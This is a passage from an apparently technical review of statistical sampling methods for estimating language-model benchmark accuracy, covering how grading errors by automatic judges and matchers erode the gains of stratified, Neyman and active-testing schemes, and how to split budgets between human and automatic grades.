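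The approximate Neyman allocation did better for 13 of the 19 systems, but its effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, people had given every answer in the five lowest-scoring strata the same grade, so moving labels from those strata to others added no error. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the allocation cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. But people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported, so the grades there still varied considerably.

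Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, which needs no estimate of the standard deviations. They also tested making the automatic scores more or less confident in 27 cases: these 19 systems, and eight pairings of two judge models with four quantities estimated from three sets of human preferences. Making the scores more confident increased the error in 26 cases, and making them less confident reduced it in 20. Liu and colleagues' offset has a similar moderating effect, which may partly explain why their allocation avoided such large losses.

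## Why grading errors hide the error of a sampling scheme

Liu and colleagues used only parsed answers so that the errors they measured would come from the sampling scheme rather than the grades. These sources of error are harder to separate with free text. Wrong grades shift every estimate and obscure the differences between strata. They can make two schemes look almost equally accurate even when, with perfect grades, one would need about half as many labels as the other.

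### Splitting the error in two

Suppose a grader has recorded a grade for every response in the pool. The error of an estimate based on a sample of those grades is:

estimate − true accuracy = (estimate − recorded accuracy) + (recorded accuracy − true accuracy)

Both accuracies are for the whole pool. The first bracket is the estimator error, and the second is the grading error.

The grader from the first example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, would accept 69% of a pool with 65% true accuracy. In the earlier sample of 100, where it accepted about 67, the estimator error is therefore −2 points and the grading error is +4. (The earlier calculation measured the grading error on the sample instead, which gave −4 and +6.)

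A sampling scheme can reduce only the estimator error. Choosing questions more cleverly brings the estimate closer to 69%, not to 65%. If the scheme gives an unbiased estimate of the recorded accuracy, then:

mean squared error = variance of the estimate + (grading error)²

If a researcher uses the same fixed grader for both the sample and the pool, and treats the recorded accuracy on the pool as the truth, no reported figure will show the grading error. The relative MSE then measures only how well the scheme predicts the accuracy that the grader records on the whole pool. Berrada and colleagues mostly took the truth from a separate test set with labels from the same source, so any labelling mistakes common to both sets would not have counted as error.

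If people grade the pool while the automatic grader scores the samples, the grading error becomes visible, but it is the same for every scheme:

relative MSE = (V_scheme + b²) / (V_uniform + b²)

Here V is the variance of each scheme's estimate and b is the grading error. Adding labels shrinks both variances but does not change b², so the ratio approaches 1 however good the scheme is.

Conversely, if people grade the sample but the automatic grader grades the whole pool, a correct estimate of 65% appears to be 4 points too low.

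### Randomness in the answers and the grades

So far, each response and each grade has been fixed. In practice, the model could have written a different response, and a matcher could have given the same response a different grade. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. The two variances add up to the total:

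total variance = variance of the questions' expected scores + average variance of the score on one question

Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

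Stratifying removes only the data noise between strata. Even a scheme that predicts difficulty perfectly cannot predict whether a model will succeed on a question it gets right half the time. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly and prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Perfect sorting by difficulty could then lower the relative MSE only to 0.67 with proportional allocation, or 0.62 with Neyman allocation.

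Wang lists answer extraction as a source of prediction noise, but a grading error can look like either prediction noise or data noise. Suppose a model answers every question correctly and a matcher wrongly rejects 10% of its responses, so the recorded scores have a variance of 0.09. If the rejections fall on different questions each time, that variance is all prediction noise. If the matcher always rejects responses to the same tenth of the questions, perhaps because their answers are formulas, the variance is all data noise, and the model appears unable to answer those questions.

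Real judges make both random and systematic errors. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that systematic differences between judges accounted for most of the variance in scores on a general benchmark and a clinical one. Random noise was lower for more capable models, but the systematic differences were not.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that such differences between judges make confidence intervals less reliable as the number of questions grows. An ordinary interval narrows with more questions, but the uncertainty from the choice of judge stays the same, so the interval contains the true value less often. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. The judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and rerunning the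 same judge added less than 0.5%. Matchers that have a reference answer probably differ less from one another than judges of borderline safety cases do.

### How wrong grades weaken stratification

Grading errors reduce the benefit of stratifying even when a researcher measures error against the recorded accuracy. If the grader's sensitivity q1 and specificity q0 are the same in every stratum, it shrinks the difference between a stratum and the pool by a factor of J, just as it shrinks the difference between two models:

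p_h − p = J (t_h − t)

Here t_h and p_h are the true and recorded accuracies of stratum h, and t and p are those of the pool. The variance between strata depends on the squares of these differences, so:

recorded variance between strata = J² × true variance between strata

With a J of 0.8, only 64% of that variance remains. Grading errors usually also add variance within strata. If every answer in a stratum is correct, the true grades don't vary, but the recorded grades do because the grader rejects some of the answers.

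Consider two strata of equal size with true accuracies of 95% and 35%, in a pool large enough to treat as infinite. The overall accuracy is 65%. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 records accuracies of 86% and 38%, or 62% overall.

| | Perfect grades | Sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between strata | 0.0900 | 0.0576 |
| Average variance within strata | 0.1375 | 0.1780 |
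| Total variance | 0.2275 | 0.2356 |
| Relative MSE, proportional allocation | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Relative MSE, Neyman allocation | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The squared standard error is the total variance divided by the number of labels under uniform sampling, and the variance within strata divided by the number of labels under proportional allocation. Under Neyman allocation with strata of equal size, the variance to divide is the square of the average standard deviation within strata. This is ((0.218 + 0.477) / 2)², or 0.121, with perfect grades and ((0.347 + 0.485) / 2)², or 0.173, with the imperfect grader.

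Neyman allocation loses most of its advantage over proportional allocation because the standard deviations of the recorded grades are closer together than the true ones. Fogliato and colleagues warn that Neyman allocation gains little when the standard deviations are similar or the evaluator estimates them badly. Here, even knowing the true standard deviations would not help. An evaluator who used them would assign 31 of every 100 labels to the easy stratum, while the best split for the recorded grades assigns 42. With the imperfect grader, the 31–69 split has a relative MSE of 0.77, slightly worse than proportional allocation.

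These figures leave out the grading error, which is −3 points. Including it raises the relative MSE for Neyman allocation from 0.74 to 0.81 with 100 labels and to 0.95 with 1,000 labels. The next table shows the same figures for better graders, using the best allocation for the recorded grades.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Relative MSE against recorded accuracy | Against true accuracy, 100 labels | Against true accuracy, 1,000 labels |
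|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.985 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

A grader that is right 98.5% of the time therefore largely removes the problem. The best matchers come close to that accuracy on clear questions with sound references, but not on answers that are hard to compare with the reference.

The direction of the errors matters as well as J. A rule-based grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 1 still has a J of 0.8, but the recorded accuracy in the example is 52%, 13 points too low. The relative MSE against the true accuracy is then 0.97 with only 100 labels. If the true accuracy were 50% and the two error rates were equal, the errors would cancel and only the J² loss would remain.

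Label savings, unlike relative MSE, are not diluted by b². With the 0.9 grader, 735 labels under Neyman allocation give the same mean squared error as 1,000 under uniform sampling, because b² adds the same amount to both. But the extra precision helps little if an evaluator wants the true accuracy. With 1,000 labels, the typical error is 3.4 points for uniform sampling and 3.3 for Neyman allocation.

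Correcting the estimate with known error rates removes the bias but divides the variance by J², which is 0.64 here. Both schemes become noisier, and the ratio of their variances stays at 0.74. Neyman allocation now has a variance of 0.173 / 0.64, or 0.271, divided by the number of labels, compared with 0.2275 divided by the number of labels for uniform sampling with perfect grades. Neyman allocation with this grader therefore needs about 119 labels to match the precision of 100 random questions with perfect grades.

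### Errors that depend on difficulty

Graders seldom make errors at the same rate on every question. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), a paper on training classifiers, gives a formula for noise that varies across examples. For right-or-wrong grades, it amounts to:

recorded accuracy = t(1 − 2η) + η − 2 Cov(t_i, η_i)

Here η_i is the chance that the grader misgrades a response to question i, whether or not the response is correct, and η is the average of η_i. The covariance is negative when the grader makes more errors on questions that the model is more likely to get wrong, and a negative covariance raises the recorded accuracy.

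Suppose the grader in the two-stratum example is wrong on 3% of easy questions and 17% of hard ones, which still averages 10%. The covariance adds 4.2 points, which raises the recorded accuracy from 62% to 66.2% and changes the grading error from −3 points to +1.2. The relative MSE against the recorded accuracy is 0.64 instead of 0.74, because the easy stratum has few grading errors and the two strata's recorded accuracies are further apart. The average error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much efficiency a scheme loses.

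A scheme can even appear to work because it predicts the grader's mistakes. For example, two strata might both have a true accuracy of 65%. One contains short names, which the grader always grades correctly. The other contains formulas, and the grader rejects half of the correct ones. The recorded accuracies are then 65% and 32.5%, so proportional allocation has a relative MSE of 0.89 against the recorded accuracy. With perfect grades, these strata would not help, so the apparent gain of 11% comes entirely from separating questions that are easy to grade from those that are hard to grade.

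With free text, a sampling scheme could easily favor questions whose answers are often misgraded. An answer that a surrogate can phrase in many ways may look uncertain, and a matcher is also more likely to reject it. A researcher who checked the scheme only against the same matcher's grades would conclude that it had found difficult questions.

### Wrong grades with large weights

LURE's large weights multiply grading errors as well as the model's real mistakes. In the earlier example with a weight of 9, one wrongly rejected response would add 9 points to the estimated error rate.

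*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling rule that makes the overall effect easy to calculate. The chance of choosing a question is proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss, which for right-or-wrong grades is the square root of the predicted chance of a wrong answer. In the two-stratum example, each hard question is about 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as each easy one.

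If the surrogate predicts each stratum's error rate exactly, weighted sampling has a relative MSE of 0.63 with perfect grades and 0.91 with the 0.9 grader. The relative MSE of stratified sampling, with an allocation based on the true standard deviations, rises only to 0.77. The increase comes mainly from the easy stratum. Only 25 of every 500 easy responses are wrong, but the grader marks 70 as incorrect, about two thirds of them by mistake. Each response marked incorrect has a weight of 2.3 if it is sampled.

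Berrada and colleagues encountered a real case on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. Active testing failed when they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the surrogate to evaluate the same model with examples in its prompt. They examined the 45 sentences on which the target's loss was above 5, meaning that it gave the stored label a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% were mislabelled. Lowering the threshold to 3, or a probability of about 5%, gave 136 sentences, of which 67% were mislabelled. Removing the 45 sentences reduced the problem, and removing all 136 restored active testing's advantage over uniform sampling.

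When a sentence has the wrong label, a strong surrogate and a strong target probably agree confidently on the right one, so the sampler is unlikely to choose the sentence. If it does, the wrong label produces a large loss, and LURE multiplies that loss by a large weight. Even with the weights capped at about 10, a loss of 5 can add 0.5 to the estimated average loss in a sample of 100. For comparison, a model that gave both labels a probability of 50% on every sentence would have an average loss of only 0.69.

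The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well in the same setting, which Berrada and colleagues see as a possible argument for weaker surrogates. However, a third of the 136 sentences had correct labels, so filtering also removed some of the model's real mistakes. Real mistakes can cause the same instability, so bad labels may not explain the whole failure. The effect should also be smaller for accuracy, where the loss on a single question cannot exceed 1.

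In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) saw similar spikes in LURE's error on handwritten digits when the sampler chose an ambiguous or mislabelled image. They instead train a surrogate on the labels, use it to predict the loss on every item in the pool, and average the predictions. An accurate surrogate can limit the effect of a wrong label, because the observed loss never enters the estimate directly.

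This protection depends on a good surrogate, because the estimate is biased if the surrogate predicts the target poorly. A fixed surrogate is not retrained, so the labels have no effect on the estimate. When Berrada and colleagues used one, the method did worse than LURE in most of their tests.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep LURE but use predicted losses to cancel some of its variance. For each sampled item, they subtract a multiple of the difference between its predicted loss and the pool's average predicted loss. These differences average to zero over the pool, so with a fixed multiple, bad predictions can make the estimate noisier but cannot bias it. The method still treats the acquired labels as correct, so a wrong label keeps its full weight. They tested the method on images and tables of numerical data, not on free-form answers.

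Choosing questions deliberately can keep mislabelled ones out of a sample. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory to choose questions suited to each model's ability. Its 100-question samples from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random samples. But the method can leave questions out because it estimates a model's ability. To estimate the recorded pool accuracy without bias, a sampling scheme has to give every question a chance of selection, including the mislabelled ones.

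### Faulty answer grouping

For free text, Liu and colleagues' method uses a program to group the surrogate's ten answers to each question by meaning. This grouping can introduce errors too, even before anyone grades the target's responses.

Suppose all ten answers to the triangle problem mean 45, but the surrogate writes them in five different forms, each twice. A program that treats each form as a different answer finds five groups. The semantic entropy is then 1.61 instead of 0, the self-consistency is 0.2 instead of 1, and the question goes into a stratum for uncertain answers. A program that groups answers too loosely instead puts a question with conflicting answers in the base stratum.

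These mistakes reduce efficiency but, like a bad allocation, don't bias the estimate, as long as the evaluator fixes the strata before seeing the labels.

The loss of efficiency can still be large. If faulty grouping moves a random fifth of the questions in each example stratum into the other, the strata's true accuracies become 83% and 47%. Even with perfect grades, the relative MSE for Neyman allocation rises from 0.53 to 0.84. With the 0.9 grader, it rises to 0.91, measured against the recorded accuracy. More labels reduce the error from poor strata but not the grading error.

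Grouping and grading errors may also be correlated if the same model groups the surrogate's answers and matches the target's answers to the references, because it may misread the same notation in both steps. The strata could then track the model's grading mistakes and produce the kind of false gain described above.

### Noise in the comparison itself

Comparing sampling schemes is difficult even when every grade is correct, because researchers usually estimate the relative MSE from simulated draws. If the estimates are roughly normal and unbiased, their squared errors have a standard deviation of √2 times their mean. The average of 3,000 squared errors then has a relative standard error of √(2/3,000), or 2.6%. A relative MSE divides one such average by another, which raises the relative standard error to about 3.7%. For a relative MSE of 80%, this is the uncertainty of roughly 3 points mentioned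 earlier.

This is why Liu and colleagues' proxy could appear to beat the optimal allocation by 5 points with 100 labels. That difference is less than twice its standard error, and the proxy did better at only this one of the five budgets. Averaging over the budgets reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points, which is still more than the average difference of 0.9 points between the two allocations.

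Reducing the standard error of a single relative MSE to 1 point would take about 26,000 draws. Uniform and stratified sampling don't need simulation, because a researcher who has graded the whole pool knows the standard deviation in each stratum and can calculate both variances exactly from the formula. LURE does need simulation, because it has no such simple formula when each choice depends on earlier labels.

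Grading errors make simulation noise matter more. In the two-stratum example with perfect grades, Neyman allocation lowers the mean squared error by 47%, about 24 times the standard error from 3,000 draws. With the 0.9 grader, 1,000 labels and human grades as the truth, the reduction is only 5.5%, less than three times its standard error, so a study with a few hundred draws would probably miss it.

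Additional draws from one set of responses also cannot show how much the result depends on that set. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, or about 40 per stratum if there are five equal strata. If the target model answered them again, a stratum's accuracy could change by several points, which could change the scheme's true relative MSE. Researchers who want to know whether a scheme works for a model in general need to repeat the comparison on new responses.

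### Injecting known errors

A direct test would start with a benchmark whose answers a program can parse reliably, then add grading errors at known rates. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Grade every response and store the results as the true grades.
2. Change each correct grade to incorrect with probability 1 − q1, and each incorrect grade to correct with probability 1 − q0. Keep the altered grades fixed, as if one grader had marked the whole pool.
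3. Run uniform sampling and the other schemes on the altered grades.
4. Calculate each relative MSE twice, once against the recorded pool accuracy and once against the true accuracy.
5. Repeat with new random errors and with different values of q1 and q0.

If the errors are independent of difficulty, the J² formula predicts the loss in step 4 without fitting. Repeating the alterations matters most in small pools. With q1 and q0 at 0.9, the standard deviation of the grading error across repetitions is about 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, but less than 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro's 12,032.

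*Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) ran a similar experiment on choosing training images, using randomly altered labels that were between 50% and 90% accurate. More accurate labels generally led to a selection closer to the one made with the true labels. But according to the paper, random errors do not depend on how difficult an image is, while a real model's errors depend on how it represents the images and how confident it is.

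A more realistic version would have a matcher grade the original free-form responses, while the parsed answers still determined the true grades. The matcher's errors would fall on awkward notation and long answers, as they do in practice. Comparing the results with those from random errors at the same average rates would show how much the pattern of errors matters. Researchers could also corrupt only the grouping of the surrogate's answers, to measure the loss this causes when every grade is correct.

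The starting grades need checking too, because a parseable benchmark can still have many grading errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, were invalid. In 93% of those, the fault was in the grading, not in the question or the stored answer. This rate is not typical, because GSM8K has especially severe grading problems in HELM.

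No published study appears to have run this test on sampling schemes for language models. The closest is *Noisy but Valid*, which simulates a judge's grades by generating true grades and flipping them at chosen rates. It uses the simulated grades to test whether a model meets a required standard, not to compare ways of choosing questions.

Work in other fields suggests that errors can change which sampling design is best. *Improving optimal subsampling through stratification* (2025) reports that, in simulations of health records with error-prone outcomes, a stratified design with a pilot sample of 200 beat its competitors when errors were few but had the highest mean squared error when they were common. The study estimated the coefficients of a statistical model, so its results don't translate directly to estimates of benchmark accuracy.

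Search engine evaluators faced a similar problem when they tried to reduce the number of documents people had to judge. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) examined methods that need fewer judgments when some assessors made large, systematic errors. The errors had little effect on the average scores but could substantially change the ranking of the systems.

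## Dividing a budget between more questions and better grades

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more questions, more responses to each question, repeated automatic grades, or human grades. Each option reduces a different kind of error.

| Purchase | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Chance variation in the questions and in the model's answers | The grader's bias |
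| More responses per question | Chance variation in the model's answers | Variation between questions, and the grader's bias |
| Repeated automatic grades | Chance variation in the grader's verdicts | The grader's consistent mistakes |
| Human grades | The grader's bias | Mistakes that people make too, such as trusting a wrong reference |

For the same number of grades, adding questions usually lowers the standard error more than adding responses to existing questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, 100 questions with one response each give a standard error of 5 points. Four responses per question lower it to 3.5 points, while 400 questions with one response each lower it to 2.5. Extra responses make sense mainly when good questions are scarce.

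Grading the same responses repeatedly helps less than it seems to. Suppose a matcher grades 1,000 correct responses. It rejects 50 of them on every run and another 100 on 30% of runs, so a single run rejects about 80. Averaging many runs makes that figure more stable but doesn't lower it, because each of the 100 unstable responses averages a grade of 0.7 instead of 1. A majority vote over five runs cuts the wrong rejections to about 66, but more runs can't cut them below 50. If the matcher rejected the unstable responses on 70% of runs, the same vote would raise the wrong rejections from about 120 to 134.

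*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a similar limit for a judge that compares pairs of items to find the best few. The judge could compare the same pair more than once. When the ranking method ignored the judge's bias, a better rule for choosing pairs raised recall only from 0.50 to 0.51 with 120 queries.

### When to call the expensive rater

If only human grades remove the grader's bias, the evaluator has to decide how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work this out for a cheap "weak rater" and an expensive "strong rater". The weak rater grades every response, and the strong rater grades each one with a known probability π. A response that only the weak rater grades contributes its weak grade G to the average. One that the strong rater also grades, as H, contributes:

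G + (H − G) / π

Suppose π is 0.1 and the weak rater rejects a correct response, so G is 0 and H is 1. The response contributes 10 if the strong rater checks it and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is 1, which equals the strong grade. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever mistakes the weak rater makes.

If π is the same for every response, its best value is:

π = √[(c_g / c_h) × M / (V − M)]

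Here c_g and c_h are the costs of a weak and a strong grade, V is the variance of the strong grades, and M is the mean squared difference between the two raters' grades. For right-or-wrong grades, M is the share of responses on which the raters disagree. When M is at least V × c_h / (c_h + c_g), the weak rater isn't worth using and the strong rater should grade every response.

If π can vary between responses, its best value for each one is proportional to the square root of the expected disagreement on that response, up to a maximum of 1. If a matcher disagrees with people on 2% of answers that are names and 18% of answers that are formulas, people should check formulas three times as often as names.

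The next table applies these rules to a model with 65% accuracy. The budget would pay for 200 human grades, and an automatic grade costs a hundredth as much as a human one. The varying rate is based on equal numbers of names and formulas.

| Design | Automatic grades | Human grades | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 0 | 200 | 3.4 |
| Fixed rate, matcher wrong on 10% | 2,030 | 180 | 2.5 |
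| Varying rate, same matcher | 2,240 | 178 | 2.3 |
| Fixed rate, matcher wrong on 3% | 4,080 | 159 | 1.5 |

A better matcher helps more here than a better choice of responses to check. All three mixed designs also need over 2,000 questions, which many benchmarks don't have. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume there are enough examples, reuse some in their experiments where necessary, and leave fixed datasets to future work.

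They identify three conditions that favour varying the rate: the weak rater's average error is low, the strong grades vary a lot, and the weak rater's errors fall mostly on recognisable examples. With right-or-wrong grades, the first and third conditions conflict, because a rater that is almost always right makes few errors on any kind of example.

Their main test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. The weak rater was a small Gemma model, and the strong rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They set the sampling rule using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the varying rate needed about 40% of the budget the strong rater alone would need. On a subset containing only the examples where Gemma was most or least certain, it needed about 50%, but its advantage over a fixed rate was larger. The estimate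 was unbiased only relative to Gemini's verdicts, so any bias in those verdicts remained.

A second test used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the cited document. Angelopoulos and colleagues had no related data to set the rule, so they labelled the first 200 examples in full. Both mixed designs still beat using the strong rater alone, but the varying rate did little better than the fixed one. A rule based on exactly where the weak rater was wrong would often have done much better, so the main difficulty was predicting its mistakes. An evaluator who can't predict them well can use the fixed rate and lose little.

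### Repeating grades where a judge varies

Other methods spend the whole budget on automatic grades. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) considers a judge whose numerical score for the same response may vary each time. Its algorithm, ROBIN, always has the judge score the response with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for that response and n is the number of scores so far. The number of scores each response receives is therefore proportional to its variance.

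ROBIN's allocation differs from Neyman allocation, which uses the standard deviation, because ROBIN minimises the largest error on any single response rather than the error of an average. With 100 queries and two responses whose standard deviations are 1 and 3, ROBIN gives them 10 and 90 queries, which makes their standard errors equal. Neyman allocation would give them 25 and 75.

The variances are unknown in practice, so a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, starts by querying every response equally often and then uses cautious upper estimates of the variances. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a set with human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. They collected 30 ratings per response from each of two judges and simulated queries by drawing from these ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.27 with ROBIN-HOOD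 and 0.41 with equal allocation. Equal allocation still had a largest error of 0.29 after 100,000 queries.

Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs roughly half as many queries as equal allocation. Across the eight combinations of judge and quality, its error at 50,000 queries was lower than that of equal allocation at 100,000 in four cases and somewhat higher in the other four. The advantage also depends on the setting for the length of the initial phase, and with a poor choice it had almost vanished by 50,000 queries.

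*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. It shows that each response needs only one judge, the one with the lowest product of price and variance. If one judge costs 1 cent and has a variance of 0.9 on a response, and another costs 10 cents and has a variance of 0.05, the products are 0.9 and 0.5, so the expensive judge is the better choice for that response, though the cheaper one may be better for another.

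Both papers assume that a judge's scores average out to the correct value. Lee, Kim and colleagues call this an idealisation that may hold approximately after calibration. In their HelpSteer2 test, which used three judges at equal prices, the adaptive method beat equal allocation, but its error seemed to level off above zero as the budget grew. They suggest that the judges' average scores may have differed from the consensus scores used as the truth.

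For right-or-wrong grades, the assumption can hold only if the judge never errs. A correct response has a true grade of 1, and any random rejection pulls its average grade below 1. Repeated grading is still useful on a benchmark because it can find unstable verdicts for a person to check.

### Putting limits on the error rates

An evaluator can also get a more accurate estimate from the same human grades by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues do in the method mentioned earlier. They use maximum likelihood, which chooses the failure rate and judge error rates that make the observed grades most probable. These values can be far from the truth when there are few human grades, so the method restricts each of the judge's error rates to an interval calculated from the human-graded responses.

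The interval is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability given the data and a uniform prior. It narrows as human grades accumulate. If the judge catches 8 of 10 known failures, the interval runs from about 60% to 88%, and if the judge catches 80 of 100, it runs from about 75% to 84%.

An interval that misses the true rate biases the result. Shen and colleagues analyse this bias when each rate is fixed at a single value. If that value is slightly wrong, the method can do better on small samples but does worse on large ones, because the bias remains while the variance advantage shrinks. When failures are rare, errors in the share of good responses that the judge wrongly flags matter most. At a failure rate of 5%, such an error biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the share of failures that the judge catches.

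The stratified version divides responses into equal groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately in each. Its largest gain, the reduction of about 30% in mean squared error mentioned earlier, came from a test in which Llama 3.3 70B judged the safety of Alpaca 7B's responses. When Llama 3.1 8B judged a toxic-comment classifier, the reduction was at most about 23%. Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover using the same human grades both to set the limits and to estimate the rates.

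### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator needs only to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, such as 25%. *Noisy but Valid* tests this with a few human grades and many judge grades. If α is the limit, a model exactly at the limit would have this share of its responses flagged by the judge:

α′ = (1 − q1) + Jα

As before, q1 is sensitivity, q0 is specificity and J is Youden's J. The model passes only if the judge flags a share clearly below α′. At the 5% significance level, the cut-off is:

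α′ − 1.645 √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − α)² q1(1 − q1)/m1]

Here n is the number of judge grades, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the human-graded set. The last two terms make the test stricter when the human-graded set is small.

The paper's simulations use 100 human grades, 10,000 judge grades and a limit of 25%. Suppose the true failure rate is 15% and 15 of the 100 human-graded responses are failures. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, α′ is 30% and the cut-off is 24.8%. Under the paper's formulas, the model then has about an 82% chance of passing. It would have an 88% chance if the evaluator ignored the judge and tested the 100 human grades alone, so adding the judge's 10,000 grades makes the test weaker. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the chance of passing with the judge rises to about 99%.

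In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model responses, the test again beat human grades alone only when the judge was good enough. Tests built on prediction-powered inference were usually even stronger. *Noisy but Valid* still recommends modelling the error rates, because the evaluator can use them to tell whether a judge is good enough. Limits on the error rates, like those of Shen and colleagues, made the test stronger, but wrong limits can let unsafe models pass too often.

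### The twice-the-data limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a bound on what any unbiased correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the true and recorded grades, automatic grades can stretch a set of human grades by at most a factor of:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is correct. The factor is then at most 2, so even unlimited automatic grades can at most halve the number of human grades needed.

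A grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth as often as the model is right, which makes the result less surprising. On a model with 90% accuracy, a judge with 90% agreement has no higher agreement than that grader, although its verdicts may carry some information. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting correct ones, the factor is only 1.8.

The proof assumes right-or-wrong grades, a random sample of responses for human grading, and an estimator that treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference. They also show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit becomes 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore reduce the number of human grades needed by at most three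 quarters.

In their experiments, the best possible factor usually stayed below 2. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers served as the reference, the factor for right-or-wrong grades exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to 2 but never reached it.

The limit need not apply to a matcher that has the reference, because comparing two answers is often much easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues make an exception for tasks where judging is substantially easier than answering. The next table applies their formula to two graders, each with sensitivity equal to its specificity.

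| True accuracy of the tested model | Largest factor, grader right on 97% | Largest factor, grader right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 97% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The matcher therefore avoids the limit only until models approach perfect scores on a benchmark, when their mistakes become as rare as the matcher's.

Wrong references also reduce the saving. If 5% of the references are wrong and the matcher rejects the correct answers to those questions, its sensitivity falls from 0.97 to about 0.92. The factor at 65% accuracy then falls from 7.9 to about 4. An evaluator will notice this only if the human graders check whether the references are correct.

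### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator has a free-form benchmark of 1,000 questions, one response to each, and enough money for 200 human grades. All the questions have specific answers, and automatic grading is cheap, so the evaluator grades every response with a rule-based program and three runs of a matcher. The evaluator then sorts the responses into four groups and draws a random sample from each for human grading. The last column shows invented true values, which the evaluator has to estimate.

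| Group | Responses | Human grades | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and matcher both accept | 400 | 30 | 99% |
| Only the matcher accepts | 200 | 35 | 94% |
| Rule and matcher both reject | 340 | 75 | 10% |
| Matcher's runs differ or give no verdict, or only the rule accepts | 60 | 60 | 55% |

People grade the whole last group, since it is small and the automatic grades provide little information about it. The other 140 human grades are divided roughly by Neyman allocation, using error rates from a pilot or an earlier evaluation. Most of them go to the rejected responses, where graders with a reference tend to make most of their mistakes. Refusals stay in the pool with their own label.

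The human graders see the question, the response and the reference, but not the automatic verdicts. They can overrule a reference if they find good evidence against it. A second person grades any response that the first finds doubtful.

The accuracy estimate weights each group's human result by the group's size. On average it gives the true accuracy of 65.1%, while the matcher's acceptances alone would give 60%. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for 200 human grades spread at random over the pool. A random sample would need about 520 human grades to reach 1.4 points. If all 30 responses in the first group turn out to be correct, the usual formula would give that group a standard error of zero, so the evaluator should use the adjusted proportion from Choi and colleagues' pilot there.

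The published result should include the estimate and its interval, the results for each group, and the numbers of refusals, missing verdicts and faulty references. It should also give the extraction rules and the matcher's name, exact version, prompt and settings. The human grades, weighted by group, yield the matcher's sensitivity and specificity, which Fiedler recommends reporting for each tested model.

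A second model needs its own 200 human grades, because the matcher may make different mistakes on its responses. If the evaluator draws the two samples independently and the second estimate is equally precise, the difference between the models has a standard error of about 2 points. A lead of less than 4 points would then not establish which model is better on these questions.
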